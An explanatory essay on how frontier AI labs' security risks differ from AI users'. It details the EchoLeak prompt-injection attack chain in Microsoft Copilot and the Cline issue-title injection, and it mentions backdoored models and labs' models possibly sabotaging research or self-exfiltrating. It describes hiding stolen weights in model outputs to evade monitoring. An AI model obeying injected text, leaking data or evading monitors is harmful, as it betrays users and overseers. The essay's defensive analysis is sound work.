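# How the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI laboratories differ from those of organisations that use AI

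## What a frontier laboratory has to protect, and what other organisations have

A frontier AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains and deploys some of the most capable AI models of its time. Far more organisations only use AI. A hospital, bank or ministry, for example, may buy access to a model that a laboratory trained, or run a copy that the maker has given away. Much of the daily cybersecurity work is the same for both, since both have staff who click on bad links and servers that need patching. But a laboratory also owns things that a hospital doesn't, some of which governments want, and if it loses them, the harm may fall mostly on people who have never dealt with the company.

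### How a model gets from training to a customer

Programmers choose a modern AI model's architecture, meaning the structure of the calculation it will perform, but training sets the huge number of values in that structure, so nobody writes the model rule by rule. During training, software repeatedly runs the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce that error. Further training, called post-training, then turns a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

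Training produces the model weights, the numerical values that encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, gives their size for a frontier model as terabytes of storage. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in a 2023 VentureBeat article, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect that file.

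To serve the model, the laboratory loads the weights onto chips in a data centre and accepts requests over the internet, either through a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. Users receive the model's answers, but the weights stay in the data centre. OpenAI said in October 2023, as VentureBeat reported, that outsiders reached its most capable models through the API and that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft. Serving a model makes its weights harder to protect. A company could keep an unused file on a machine with no network connection, but customers expect answers at any hour, and RAND lists that demand among the constraints on how far a laboratory can isolate its models.

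Most organisations that use AI receive only a model's outputs. Some download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to take, and run it on their own machines. A thief could copy those weights but could just as easily download them, so RAND leaves published models out of its analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers lose track of the copies as versions spread and cannot reverse their design and training decisions after release, so they have to get those decisions right beforehand.

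A laboratory also has to protect what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This knowledge sits in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND had already judged the architecture harder to secure than the weights, because the architecture takes up little space, an engineer can memorise it, and many people need to know it, whereas most work with the weights does not require anyone to read the whole file.

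The hospital would have patient records, staff passwords and payment systems to protect even without AI. Its chatbot adds the questions and documents that people enter into it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security professionals sort what can go wrong into three categories. The standard wording comes from the *information security* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

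Confidentiality means limiting information to those allowed to see it, whether to protect personal privacy or a trade secret. A laboratory loses it when an outsider copies the weights. A hospital with a chatbot that answers patients' questions from their records, for example, would lose it if the chatbot showed one patient another's diagnosis.

Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. At the hospital, somebody might alter the dosing guideline that the chatbot uses for its answers. A pharmacist may well notice, and the hospital can restore the old version. At a laboratory, the more troubling case is tampering with the model itself, because a change to the weights can be very hard to detect. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off), gives the example of an autonomous military drone that works normally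 in testing but fails to engage targets when it recognises an adversary's markers on them. A tampered model would also affect organisations that use it, including the hospital.

Availability means timely and reliable access. If the hospital's chatbot goes down, patients ring the front desk. An outage of the laboratory's servers cuts off every customer that depends on them at once, and may be the reason the hospital's chatbot went down.

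### The threat model

A threat model is an organisation's account of what it has to defend against. It lists the assets worth protecting, the attackers who might want them and what those attackers can do, how they could get in, and the consequences if they succeed. A first draft for the hospital is easy to write. The assets are the records and the working systems. The attackers are mostly criminals after money, who get in with a stolen password or a message that tricks the chatbot. The result is leaked data, fraud or a week of cancelled appointments.

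*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a demanding current threat model for a laboratory. The main adversary is one of the world's most capable cyber institutions carrying out its top-priority operation, comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It could attack through insiders, suppliers, physical break-ins, networks and side channels, which reveal secrets through by-products such as a machine's timing or power use. The primary use case is a laboratory close to automating its own research, when a model may be worth more for its work inside the company than for anything the company sells. These figures describe the strongest attacker that a defence should be designed to withstand and do not predict how often such an attacker will appear.

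The two drafts obviously differ, but it is harder to tell which of the four parts differ in kind and which only in degree. If the hospital faces the same thing in a smaller amount, the difference is one of degree, and a laboratory mostly needs more of the protection that a hospital already buys. If the hospital has no counterpart, the difference is one of kind, and more of that protection may not help.

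The routes attackers use seem least likely to differ in kind, since a stolen password gives access to a laboratory much as it does to a hospital. Whether the attackers themselves differ is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likens the threats to AI laboratories to those facing defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. If that is right, the threats to laboratories are unlike those facing ordinary businesses but not unique, and laboratories could learn from organisations that already face them.

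There is a stronger case that the consequences of theft differ. RAND observes that laboratories always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and that the interests of the broader public add another because future models may be important to national security. In the VentureBeat article, Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the people most likely to be harmed by traditional open-source software were those who had installed it, whereas with model weights they are the people whom a user of the model targets, such as victims of identity theft by deepfake. She was talking about openly released models, but the point also applies to stolen ones.

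### Where the idea came from

The idea that AI developers need their own threat model predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project urged people worried about global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. They expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects with growing skill and money, and they named two harms that theft could cause. A malicious or careless thief might be the first to deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. Theft would also make the race between developers closer, and they might then rush deployment, leaving too little time for testing and for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

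Neither harm falls mainly on the company that suffers the theft, which was the new part of the argument. The evidence for it was thin. Zabel and Muehlhauser relied on what they took to be a common view among people who had studied the question for years, though they granted that these people disagreed about the details. Their first-hand knowledge was of the job market. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees since February 2018 and had not found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere. They estimated existing demand for such specialists in work on catastrophic risk at roughly 3 to 15 people.

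Three years later Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, developed the worry into a fuller argument about attacks by states. AI systems are complex, because they depend on laptops, cloud services, data pipelines and training clusters, and on the people with access to all of them. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 31 authors, and the core of the Linux operating system has more than 20 million lines of code. Any of these components might give an attacker a way in. Ladish and Heim thought that keeping ordinary cybercriminals out of a modern AI project was difficult but manageable, and that keeping a state out was extremely difficult.

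They argued that states would target the laboratories for military advantage and industrial espionage, and above all if states came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that advanced AI was strategically important. As a precedent, they cited Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. They counted the laboratories' suppliers as targets too, and concluded that companies this important should have security on a par with that of national governments.

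Ladish and Heim also cite two attacks that they suspected were the work of teenagers. Intruders hijacked prominent Twitter accounts in 2020 by manipulating a handful of employees, and a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia. A plan against intelligence services is of little use to a laboratory that cannot stop attackers like these, and there was still far to go. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, had been Anthropic's entire security team at the time of the post.

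One reader of the post accepted that stopping state hackers was extremely hard but doubted that it mattered much, because very little AI capabilities research spreads between researchers through espionage. Another asked what there was to steal when laboratories described their methods in detailed papers and outsiders soon rebuilt whatever they held back. Ladish replied that norms were slowly moving towards secrecy. A third thought that spying might occasionally make the world safer, since a developer that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners.

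The first objection is a good one, but only for know-how. Ideas spread through publication, conversation and people changing jobs, and a spy adds little while most of this happens openly. Weights are terabytes of numbers that don't spread this way, so an outsider who wants them must get them from the laboratory or pay to train their own model. The reader who raised the objection did add that AI systems with the wrong goals obviously should not leak. Even for know-how, the objection depends on how much the laboratories publish. The more they keep to themselves, the more there is for a spy to collect, and by 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were treating algorithmic insights as secrets whose disclosure could erode a technological lead. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for how much research spreads through espionage, so the disagreement was one of judgement.

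RAND then studied the threat systematically, and its 2023 interim report, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and three others, listed about 40 distinct ways to get at model weights. According to VentureBeat, the report said there was empirical evidence that people actively carry out these attacks. The method in the 2024 final report supports a weaker claim. RAND looked for real attacks on digital systems in general. It also included an attack if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several testified to cases that were not public. The list is good evidence that the attacks work somewhere, but it does not show that anyone has used all of them against a laboratory.

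For the final report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 national security personnel. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by capability and matched them with five levels of defence. The report covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excluded know-how, training data, and the integrity and availability of models, though RAND called all of these important.

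Later threat models cover some of what RAND left out. *AI Integrity* addresses sabotage and identifies states as the most likely culprits. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats the laboratory's own models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the laboratory, but its current revision contains no measures specific to that threat.

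## The risks of an organisation that only uses AI

In the hospital's first-draft threat model, criminals get in by using a stolen password or by sending a message that tricks the chatbot. Hospitals have dealt with stolen passwords for decades, but tricking a chatbot is a newer method that works because of how language models process text.

### Prompt injection

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably separates commands from material the model should only read. An outsider who adds text to one of those documents may therefore be able to give the model instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. In the indirect form, the text arrives through an email, a web page or a file, so the attacker doesn't need an account with the organisation or access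 to the chatbot.

Web developers have long faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. They can prevent most of it by checking that the input has the expected structure. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that this defence does not carry over because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the attacker can reach through the model. A chatbot that only answers questions about parking will give bad parking advice if tricked. An assistant that reads staff mail could leak it, and an agent, which acts through tools such as a command line, can do damage directly. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) lists five kinds of participant in a typical deployment: the company that supplies the model, the sources of its training data,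 the customers, the outside data that customers give the model, and the outside systems the model consults. Misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the lost data

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and other office software, and it can read whatever mail and files the employee using it can read. Reddy and Gujral retrace the attack from the researchers' account.

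The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business. It might ask the reader to compile confidential project files for compliance purposes and not to mention the email in any reply. Microsoft's injection classifier would have flagged a crude command addressed to Copilot, but it missed one phrased as a request to a person. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot something, such as what is new on a project. Copilot then gathers material that seems relevant and puts the attacker's email in the same prompt as the internal files.

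Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The injected instructions made Copilot write a web address on the attacker's server, with the most sensitive details it had found added to the end. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links from Copilot's answers, but it did not remove links written in a notation that puts the address at the bottom of the text, like a footnote. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker had Copilot present the address as an image. The chat window loads images automatically, and in doing so it sends out the full address, including the sensitive details.

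The last barrier was that the browser would load images only from an approved list of domains. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches a preview of any address it receives, so the request went to Teams, and Teams forwarded it to the attacker. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a "weaponized" injection that took data from a product in use. That is too strong, because researchers proved that the attack worked but there are no known victims.

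Several controls would have stopped the attack. Reddy and Gujral most emphasise separating text from outside senders from internal documents. A mild version labels outside text and tells the model not to obey it, but a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email may well ignore the label too. A strict version would keep outside mail out of the prompt when Copilot is working with confidential files, though some answers would then miss relevant messages. The most reliable fix was probably to exclude from the approved list any service that forwards requests to anybody, because this works however the model behaves. A hospital could not have made that change, since Microsoft controlled the list. It could only have reduced the number of files Copilot could access.

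Similar flaws keep appearing. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026), the programmer Simon Willison described one in the mail assistant Superhuman that let a single untrusted email make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, some of them medical or legal, to an attacker's online form. He traced it to the same kind of gap in the approved list, which allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms. A form stores whatever data arrives in the web address. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, sent the request from the provider's own servers, so the customer's monitoring might have shown nothing. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, which let attackers extract data through a crafted link.

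Each patch closes one way out but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem a company solves once. Rescorla advises assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

It is less clear how often criminals use the technique. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. Most of the matches were harmless, often research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google attributed most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. However, the search would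 have missed attacks sent by private email, as in EchoLeak, because the archive contains none. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) classifies two flaws in business agents as real thefts of data, but it is weak evidence because an AI system generated at least part of the entry.

### Agents with too much access

An attack on Cline, which makes a popular AI coding tool, provides better evidence of real harm. Cline kept its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug. In December 2025 it set up Claude, Anthropic's model, to read each new issue and draft a first response. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a configuration error let Claude run arbitrary commands.

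An attacker therefore only had to write instructions into the title of an issue. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how the resulting commands could plant altered files in a cache, a store of files that Cline's other automated jobs reused. Some of those jobs published nightly test versions of the tool and held the credentials to do so. These credentials had the same powers as those for the real product, so whoever stole them could send malware to every user.

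On 17 February 2026 somebody published an altered version of Cline. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that for about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got a second program without being asked. This was OpenClaw, another AI agent, with full access to the machine. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a count of roughly 4,000 downloads, though the number of compromised machines may differ. Khan said he had tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's code and had no part in the attack. Most accounts assume the attacker used the route he found, although one headline listed in the AI Incident Database calls part of it "suspected".

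Any of three ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack. Cline could have blocked the agent that sorted bug reports from running commands, which it did not need to do. It could have used separate credentials for test versions, so that stealing one would not give access to the real product. It could also have cancelled every exposed credential once it had removed the faulty workflow, which it did by 9 February, eight days before the attack. If the thief did get in through that workflow, this would have made the stolen credential useless.

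Excessive permissions are an old problem. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites a finding that 83% of incidents in which an attacker gained higher privileges involved no software flaw. CIS is a nonprofit that publishes the configuration standards it recommends there. An AI agent makes the problem worse because it acts on text from strangers, at any hour, with whatever permissions somebody gave it at the start. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better permission systems for agents third among the most important tasks in AI security. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents.

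For the programmers who installed the altered version, the same event was a supply-chain attack. They had updated a package they trusted and had made no mistake with an agent of their own. A plug-in or a downloaded model carries the same risk. Rescorla considers models that run on an organisation's own machines somewhat safer than hosted ones, because the data stay there. He warns, however, that such models may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained them.

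### Leaks by staff and trouble at the supplier

If a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a personal chatbot account to get a summary, the diagnosis goes to a company that has no contract with the hospital, even though no attacker is involved. Security teams call this use of unapproved tools "shadow AI", and it is easy to mismeasure. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, but this figure combines approved and unapproved use. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the same 45% as unapproved use.

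Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-company accounts. Among the data-protection alerts it examined, shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious action by insiders, with four times the previous year's share. Staff most often submitted source code. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the violations.

ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that the security vendor Netskope counted an average of 223 incidents per organisation per month in which users sent sensitive data to AI applications. Regulated data, such as health or financial records, made up 54% of the violations. Netskope also found that 47% of generative AI users had personal accounts. This is well below Verizon's figure, so the level depends on which company's customers are counted. Both companies count data leaving the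 organisation but do not show how often this harms anyone, and most pasted text may never cause harm. The obvious control is to give staff an approved tool good enough that they prefer it, under a contract that says what the supplier may do with the data.

Even then, the hospital has to trust its supplier. A customer of a hosted model relies on the provider to protect the data it sends and to return honest answers. Verizon found that 48% of all breaches involved a third party, a share 60% higher than the year before, though that figure covers suppliers of every kind, not just AI companies. The hospital can prepare for an outage by keeping a way to work without the chatbot. It can do much less about a break-in at the supplier, except send less data.

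### Attackers who use AI

Criminals can use AI to attack an organisation even if it uses none itself. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 threat actors and found that AI-assisted text in phishing emails had doubled in a year. The median actor had researched or used AI help for 15 known attack techniques. Most of the malware that AI helped to write did what existing malware already did, and less than 2.5% of the cases involved techniques with no more than one known example. On this evidence, AI was mainly making familiar attacks quicker and cheaper.

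Attackers' use of AI can still change who gets attacked. Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* argues that most people and organisations have been safe because nobody bothered to attack them. A clinic's unpatched mail server is a small risk as long as a break-in takes a skilled person several days and richer targets exist. If a criminal can run hundreds of attempts at once for very little money, a success rate of a few per cent is enough. Manheim concedes that models might not yet do this reliably. However, he was writing about the systems of 2025, and Verizon's data end in November 2025. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

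### What the surveys measure

The best-known cost figures come from IBM (2026), which sponsored and analysed a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million. One in four malicious breaches involved attackers using AI, and those cost $6 million on average. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that deepfake impersonation accounted for 45% of the AI attacks. It also reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year and cost $5.39 million on average.

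Attacks on AI systems themselves were involved in 21% of the breaches, up from 13%. The most common causes were in the systems around the model: compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins in 27% of cases and badly configured cloud services in another 27%. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports an average cost of roughly $6 million each for prompt injection and for inversion, in which an attacker extracts sensitive data from a model. But 21% of 602 is only about 126 organisations, and each type of attack accounts for only some of those, so one very expensive case could change these averages considerably.

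Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) reviewed 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025, about 38,000 of which had recorded losses. The median loss it analysed was about $83,000, roughly a sixtieth of IBM's figure for the average cost of a breach. One in ten losses exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million.

The two results are compatible, because a few enormous losses pull an average up, and Verizon notes that its own average would also run to seven figures. The samples also differ, since many of Verizon's claimants were small businesses. Large companies lose more. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) cites a report by the insurer Chubb in which companies with at least $1 billion in revenue had an average claim of $4.4 million in 2025, twice the previous year's. A hospital that wants to know what a typical incident would cost should start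 from the claims data for organisations of its size, then look separately at the rare losses that could force it to close.

All of the publishers have an interest in the subject. Chubb sells cyber insurance, insurers founded the organisation that supplied Verizon's claims, Verizon and Netskope sell security services, and Anthropic sells AI. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents the figures alongside advice to secure agents' identities and monitor AI systems, and IBM sells software for such work. The claims data deserve the most trust on costs, because insurers lose money if they misjudge them. But they are least informative about AI, because the published breakdown sorts losses into categories such as ransomware and fraud and doesn't identify the incidents that involved AI.

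### Guidance and basic controls

Guidance for AI users mostly extends what security teams already do. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Many developers also work from lists published by the nonprofit OWASP, which has long covered the worst weaknesses in web applications and now keeps a list for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition of that list ranks prompt injection first.

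Reddy and Gujral matched each step of EchoLeak to an entry in an earlier edition of that list and to a control in NIST's general catalogue. For instance, they matched the way Copilot pulled a stranger's email into internal work to "excessive agency" in the list and "least privilege" in the catalogue. Least privilege means that a program should have only the access its task requires. Most of the other controls they name, such as checking inputs and restricting where data may flow, are just as general. An organisation that applied these controls strictly to its chatbot would have largely contained an attack that nobody had seen before.

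Many organisations do not apply them. In IBM's study, 92% of those with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. We can't tell from this how many incidents the controls would have prevented, because the study covers only organisations that were breached. Verizon's figures on patching are easier to interpret. Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as already exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days. Faster patching would not stop an attack like EchoLeak, but it would close a route that attackers use far more often.

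Stolen money is also easier to recover than the privacy of leaked information. Insurers pay for much of the loss, and police can sometimes retrieve a fraudulent transfer if the victim reports it quickly. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay the ransom. The hospital can reissue passwords and restore files, but it cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again, and the patient may suffer for years. Insurance claims cover the policyholder's losses, including those from lawsuits, but leave out the harm to patients who never sue, so they cannot prove that losses stay with the organisation. A better reason to think so is that the hospital mostly holds information about its own patients, staff and finances, which limits whom a thief can hurt with it.

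### Organisations in between

Attacks on some AI users, however, can harm people and businesses far beyond those who chose to deal with them, as when an attack on a power company's AI systems stops the electricity. In IBM's study, 62% of the attacks that used AI hit critical infrastructure, with financial services and energy most affected. That share partly reflects which organisations took part and how broadly IBM defines critical infrastructure, but the harm to outsiders is real whatever the exact number. Such companies had this problem long before they bought any AI, and for them the main question about a new AI agent is whether it can reach the machinery.

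Spies also target organisations other than AI laboratories. Verizon found an espionage motive in 2% of breaches in healthcare, 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. A university or an aircraft-parts maker may therefore need to plan for patient attackers with goals other than money, even if it has never trained a model.

Software suppliers can also spread harm widely. Attacks and faults in widely used software made up 2% of the insurance claims in Verizon's data, but the costliest 2.5% of those claims each exceeded $100 million. Those sums were policy limits, so the victims lost more. The Cline incident was a small example of how a mistake with an AI agent can start such an event.

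The laboratories' own suppliers are harder to classify. A cloud company that hosts a frontier model may have the weights on its machines, as Microsoft did when OpenAI shared unreleased models with it. That part of its business needs to withstand the same thieves as the laboratory. A chip designer doesn't hold the weights, but a hidden flaw in its products could let an attacker into the data centres that do.

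Organisations with early access to a restricted model, such as a security company testing it before release, usually get only its outputs. But a thief who takes over their account can use abilities that the laboratory is withholding from the public, possibly against people who have no connection with either company. It makes little difference to those people whether the attacker stole a login or the model, but the laboratory can monitor and close an account, and it has no such control over copied weights.

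## Theft of model weights

RAND's 2024 study focuses on the weights because they are the product of almost everything a laboratory spends money on. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of years of chip time, spread over many chips running at once. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both companies also had to gather the data and do the research that made this training work. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all this without paying for it.

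RAND lists only two things that the thief still needs, the computing power to run the model and its architecture. In 2024, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy nearly 12 trillion words of output. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the way the weights are arranged. RAND's list is perhaps a little short, because running a very large model also takes engineers who can spread it over dozens of chips, but such engineers work at many companies.

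The developer of a stolen model also cannot monitor how the thief uses it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's disclosure that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them, which it could do partly because Claude runs on systems that the company oversees. It would not be able to monitor a copy running on a thief's own machines, and the thief could also remove the model's safeguards, as users of open-weight models can.

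### Compared with a stolen customer database

In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and took data belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* reports that the data included the driving licences of 7,870 people in the three US states for which it gives figures. The thieves may use the licences to impersonate those drivers, but Uber knows who the drivers are and is writing to them and offering credit monitoring.

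When a model is stolen, the victims are the people the thief later uses it against, who may live in a country where the laboratory has no customers. The laboratory can't notify them, because nobody knows at the time of the theft who they will be.

Nobody can undo either theft, but an organisation can often make stolen data less useful. A bank can cancel a card, and Fireworks replaced the passwords and keys that the intruders might have used. A laboratory cannot disable stolen weights, because the thief's copy runs without contacting the laboratory, and the copy keeps working even after the laboratory trains newer models. Nobody can verify a thief's promise to delete the file. A court could order a known company to stop using the model, but a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to obey. The laboratory may not notice the theft at all, because copying leaves the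 original in place.

The laboratory can still limit the damage. It has the same model as the thief, so it could, for example, use the model to look for flaws in widely used software and warn the makers before the thief exploits those flaws.

### Size as a defence

A list of a million patients' names and addresses might take up 100 megabytes, which could leave a hospital's network in a few seconds without anybody noticing. A frontier model takes up terabytes. RAND counts this in the laboratory's favour, because so large a transfer is easier to spot or block. The time it takes follows from a simple formula:

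time = size ÷ (compression factor × outgoing rate)

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could send them out in about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, which a data centre's connection can carry. The transfer would probably finish before anyone had reacted to an alarm. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 23 days, or about 1.4 days if the thief first compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size. A laboratory that wants more time to respond therefore has to keep the outgoing rate low and guess how far a thief could compress the weights.

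The formula covers only theft over a network. A 2-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket, so the size of the weights offers little protection against someone who can plug a drive into a machine that stores them and leave with a copy.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

Companies often compress their models two to four times to make them cheaper to run. They rarely go much further, because the compressed model still has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief doesn't have to serve customers, so they can compress the file much more, then repair some of the damage with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

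In one scenario, a thief has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the model's weights there. The thief is an outsider and cannot carry the weights out on a drive, as an employee might. Because the laboratory inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers and collect them through fake customer accounts. The scenario assumes a fixed chance each day that the laboratory notices, and the theft fails if that happens before the last piece is out.

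The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. Brown and colleagues compressed them to 1.15 bits each. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. After repair training, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits the score fell to 48.4%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The repair used only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Random weights given the same repair training did no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

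A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Compressing it to about 1.5 bits per weight lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even roughly fivefold compression lowered the score by 5 points. The model received a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one, which may explain some of the loss.

The paper's summary claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but these scores do not support the upper end of that range. The best evidence for it comes from Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model whose 70 billion weights stayed close to their original values after 160-fold compression. The researchers lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked well. The same measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress. If so, frontier models, which are larger still, would be easier to steal. A cautious laboratory could plan for compression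 of tenfold or somewhat more, with some loss of quality, and treat a factor of 100 as possible but unproven.

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long it would take to steal the weights from a service like the one that runs GPT-4. They assume that the model has 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes of data, and that the thief has 200,000 fake accounts, about 0.2% of daily users, and can use a tenth of the data in each answer. The times below are based on these assumptions, with 32-fold compression as the extreme case.

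| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper assumes that the laboratory has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. At that rate, a thief with text-only accounts has about a 0.25% chance of getting the uncompressed file out, and compression raises that to 83%. But the 0.1% is a guess, and the paper calls the value "highly situational". If the daily chance were 1%, the 83% would drop to about 15%. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that a thief who sends more data per day is easier to notice, so the shortest times in the table probably make theft look easier than it is.

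### Limiting and checking what leaves

In the table, a thief could hide even the uncompressed weights in a video service's outgoing traffic and extract them within hours, while doing the same through a text service might take years. Upload limits slow such theft by restricting a server to sending only as much data as its customers need. Brown and colleagues consider these limits among the simplest and most effective defences, and credit them to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt, who also suggested compressing the answers so that the limit could be lower still. The limit has to be set on separate equipment, because an intruder who controls the server could remove a limit set there.

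Products that generate speech or images need more bandwidth than those that generate only text. For these products, a laboratory could keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and use other machines to turn the text into speech or images. The heavy traffic would then come from machines that do not hold the language model's weights.

An upload limit alone still lets a lot of data out. By the paper's figures, 100 million people who each receive 10 pages a day would together receive about 3 terabytes daily, nearly the size of the whole model. A thief who could use all of that traffic would finish in little more than a day. The theft takes much longer because most answers go to real customers, and even the answers sent to fake accounts have to look normal.

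A laboratory can make it harder to hide data in its model's answers by checking that the model really produced them. Brown and colleagues point to work by Rinberg and others (2025) on this method, called inference verification. A language model chooses each word partly at random, but a laboratory can record the random numbers it used. If a second, trusted machine then processes the same request with the same numbers, it should produce almost the same answer. A larger difference may mean that somebody changed the words to carry hidden data. Tiny differences also occur without tampering, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way, so a thief could still hide a little data among them. Combining the method with an upload limit makes it promising, because the thief can then use only a fraction of an already small channel. The method fails if the intruder also controls the checking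 machine.

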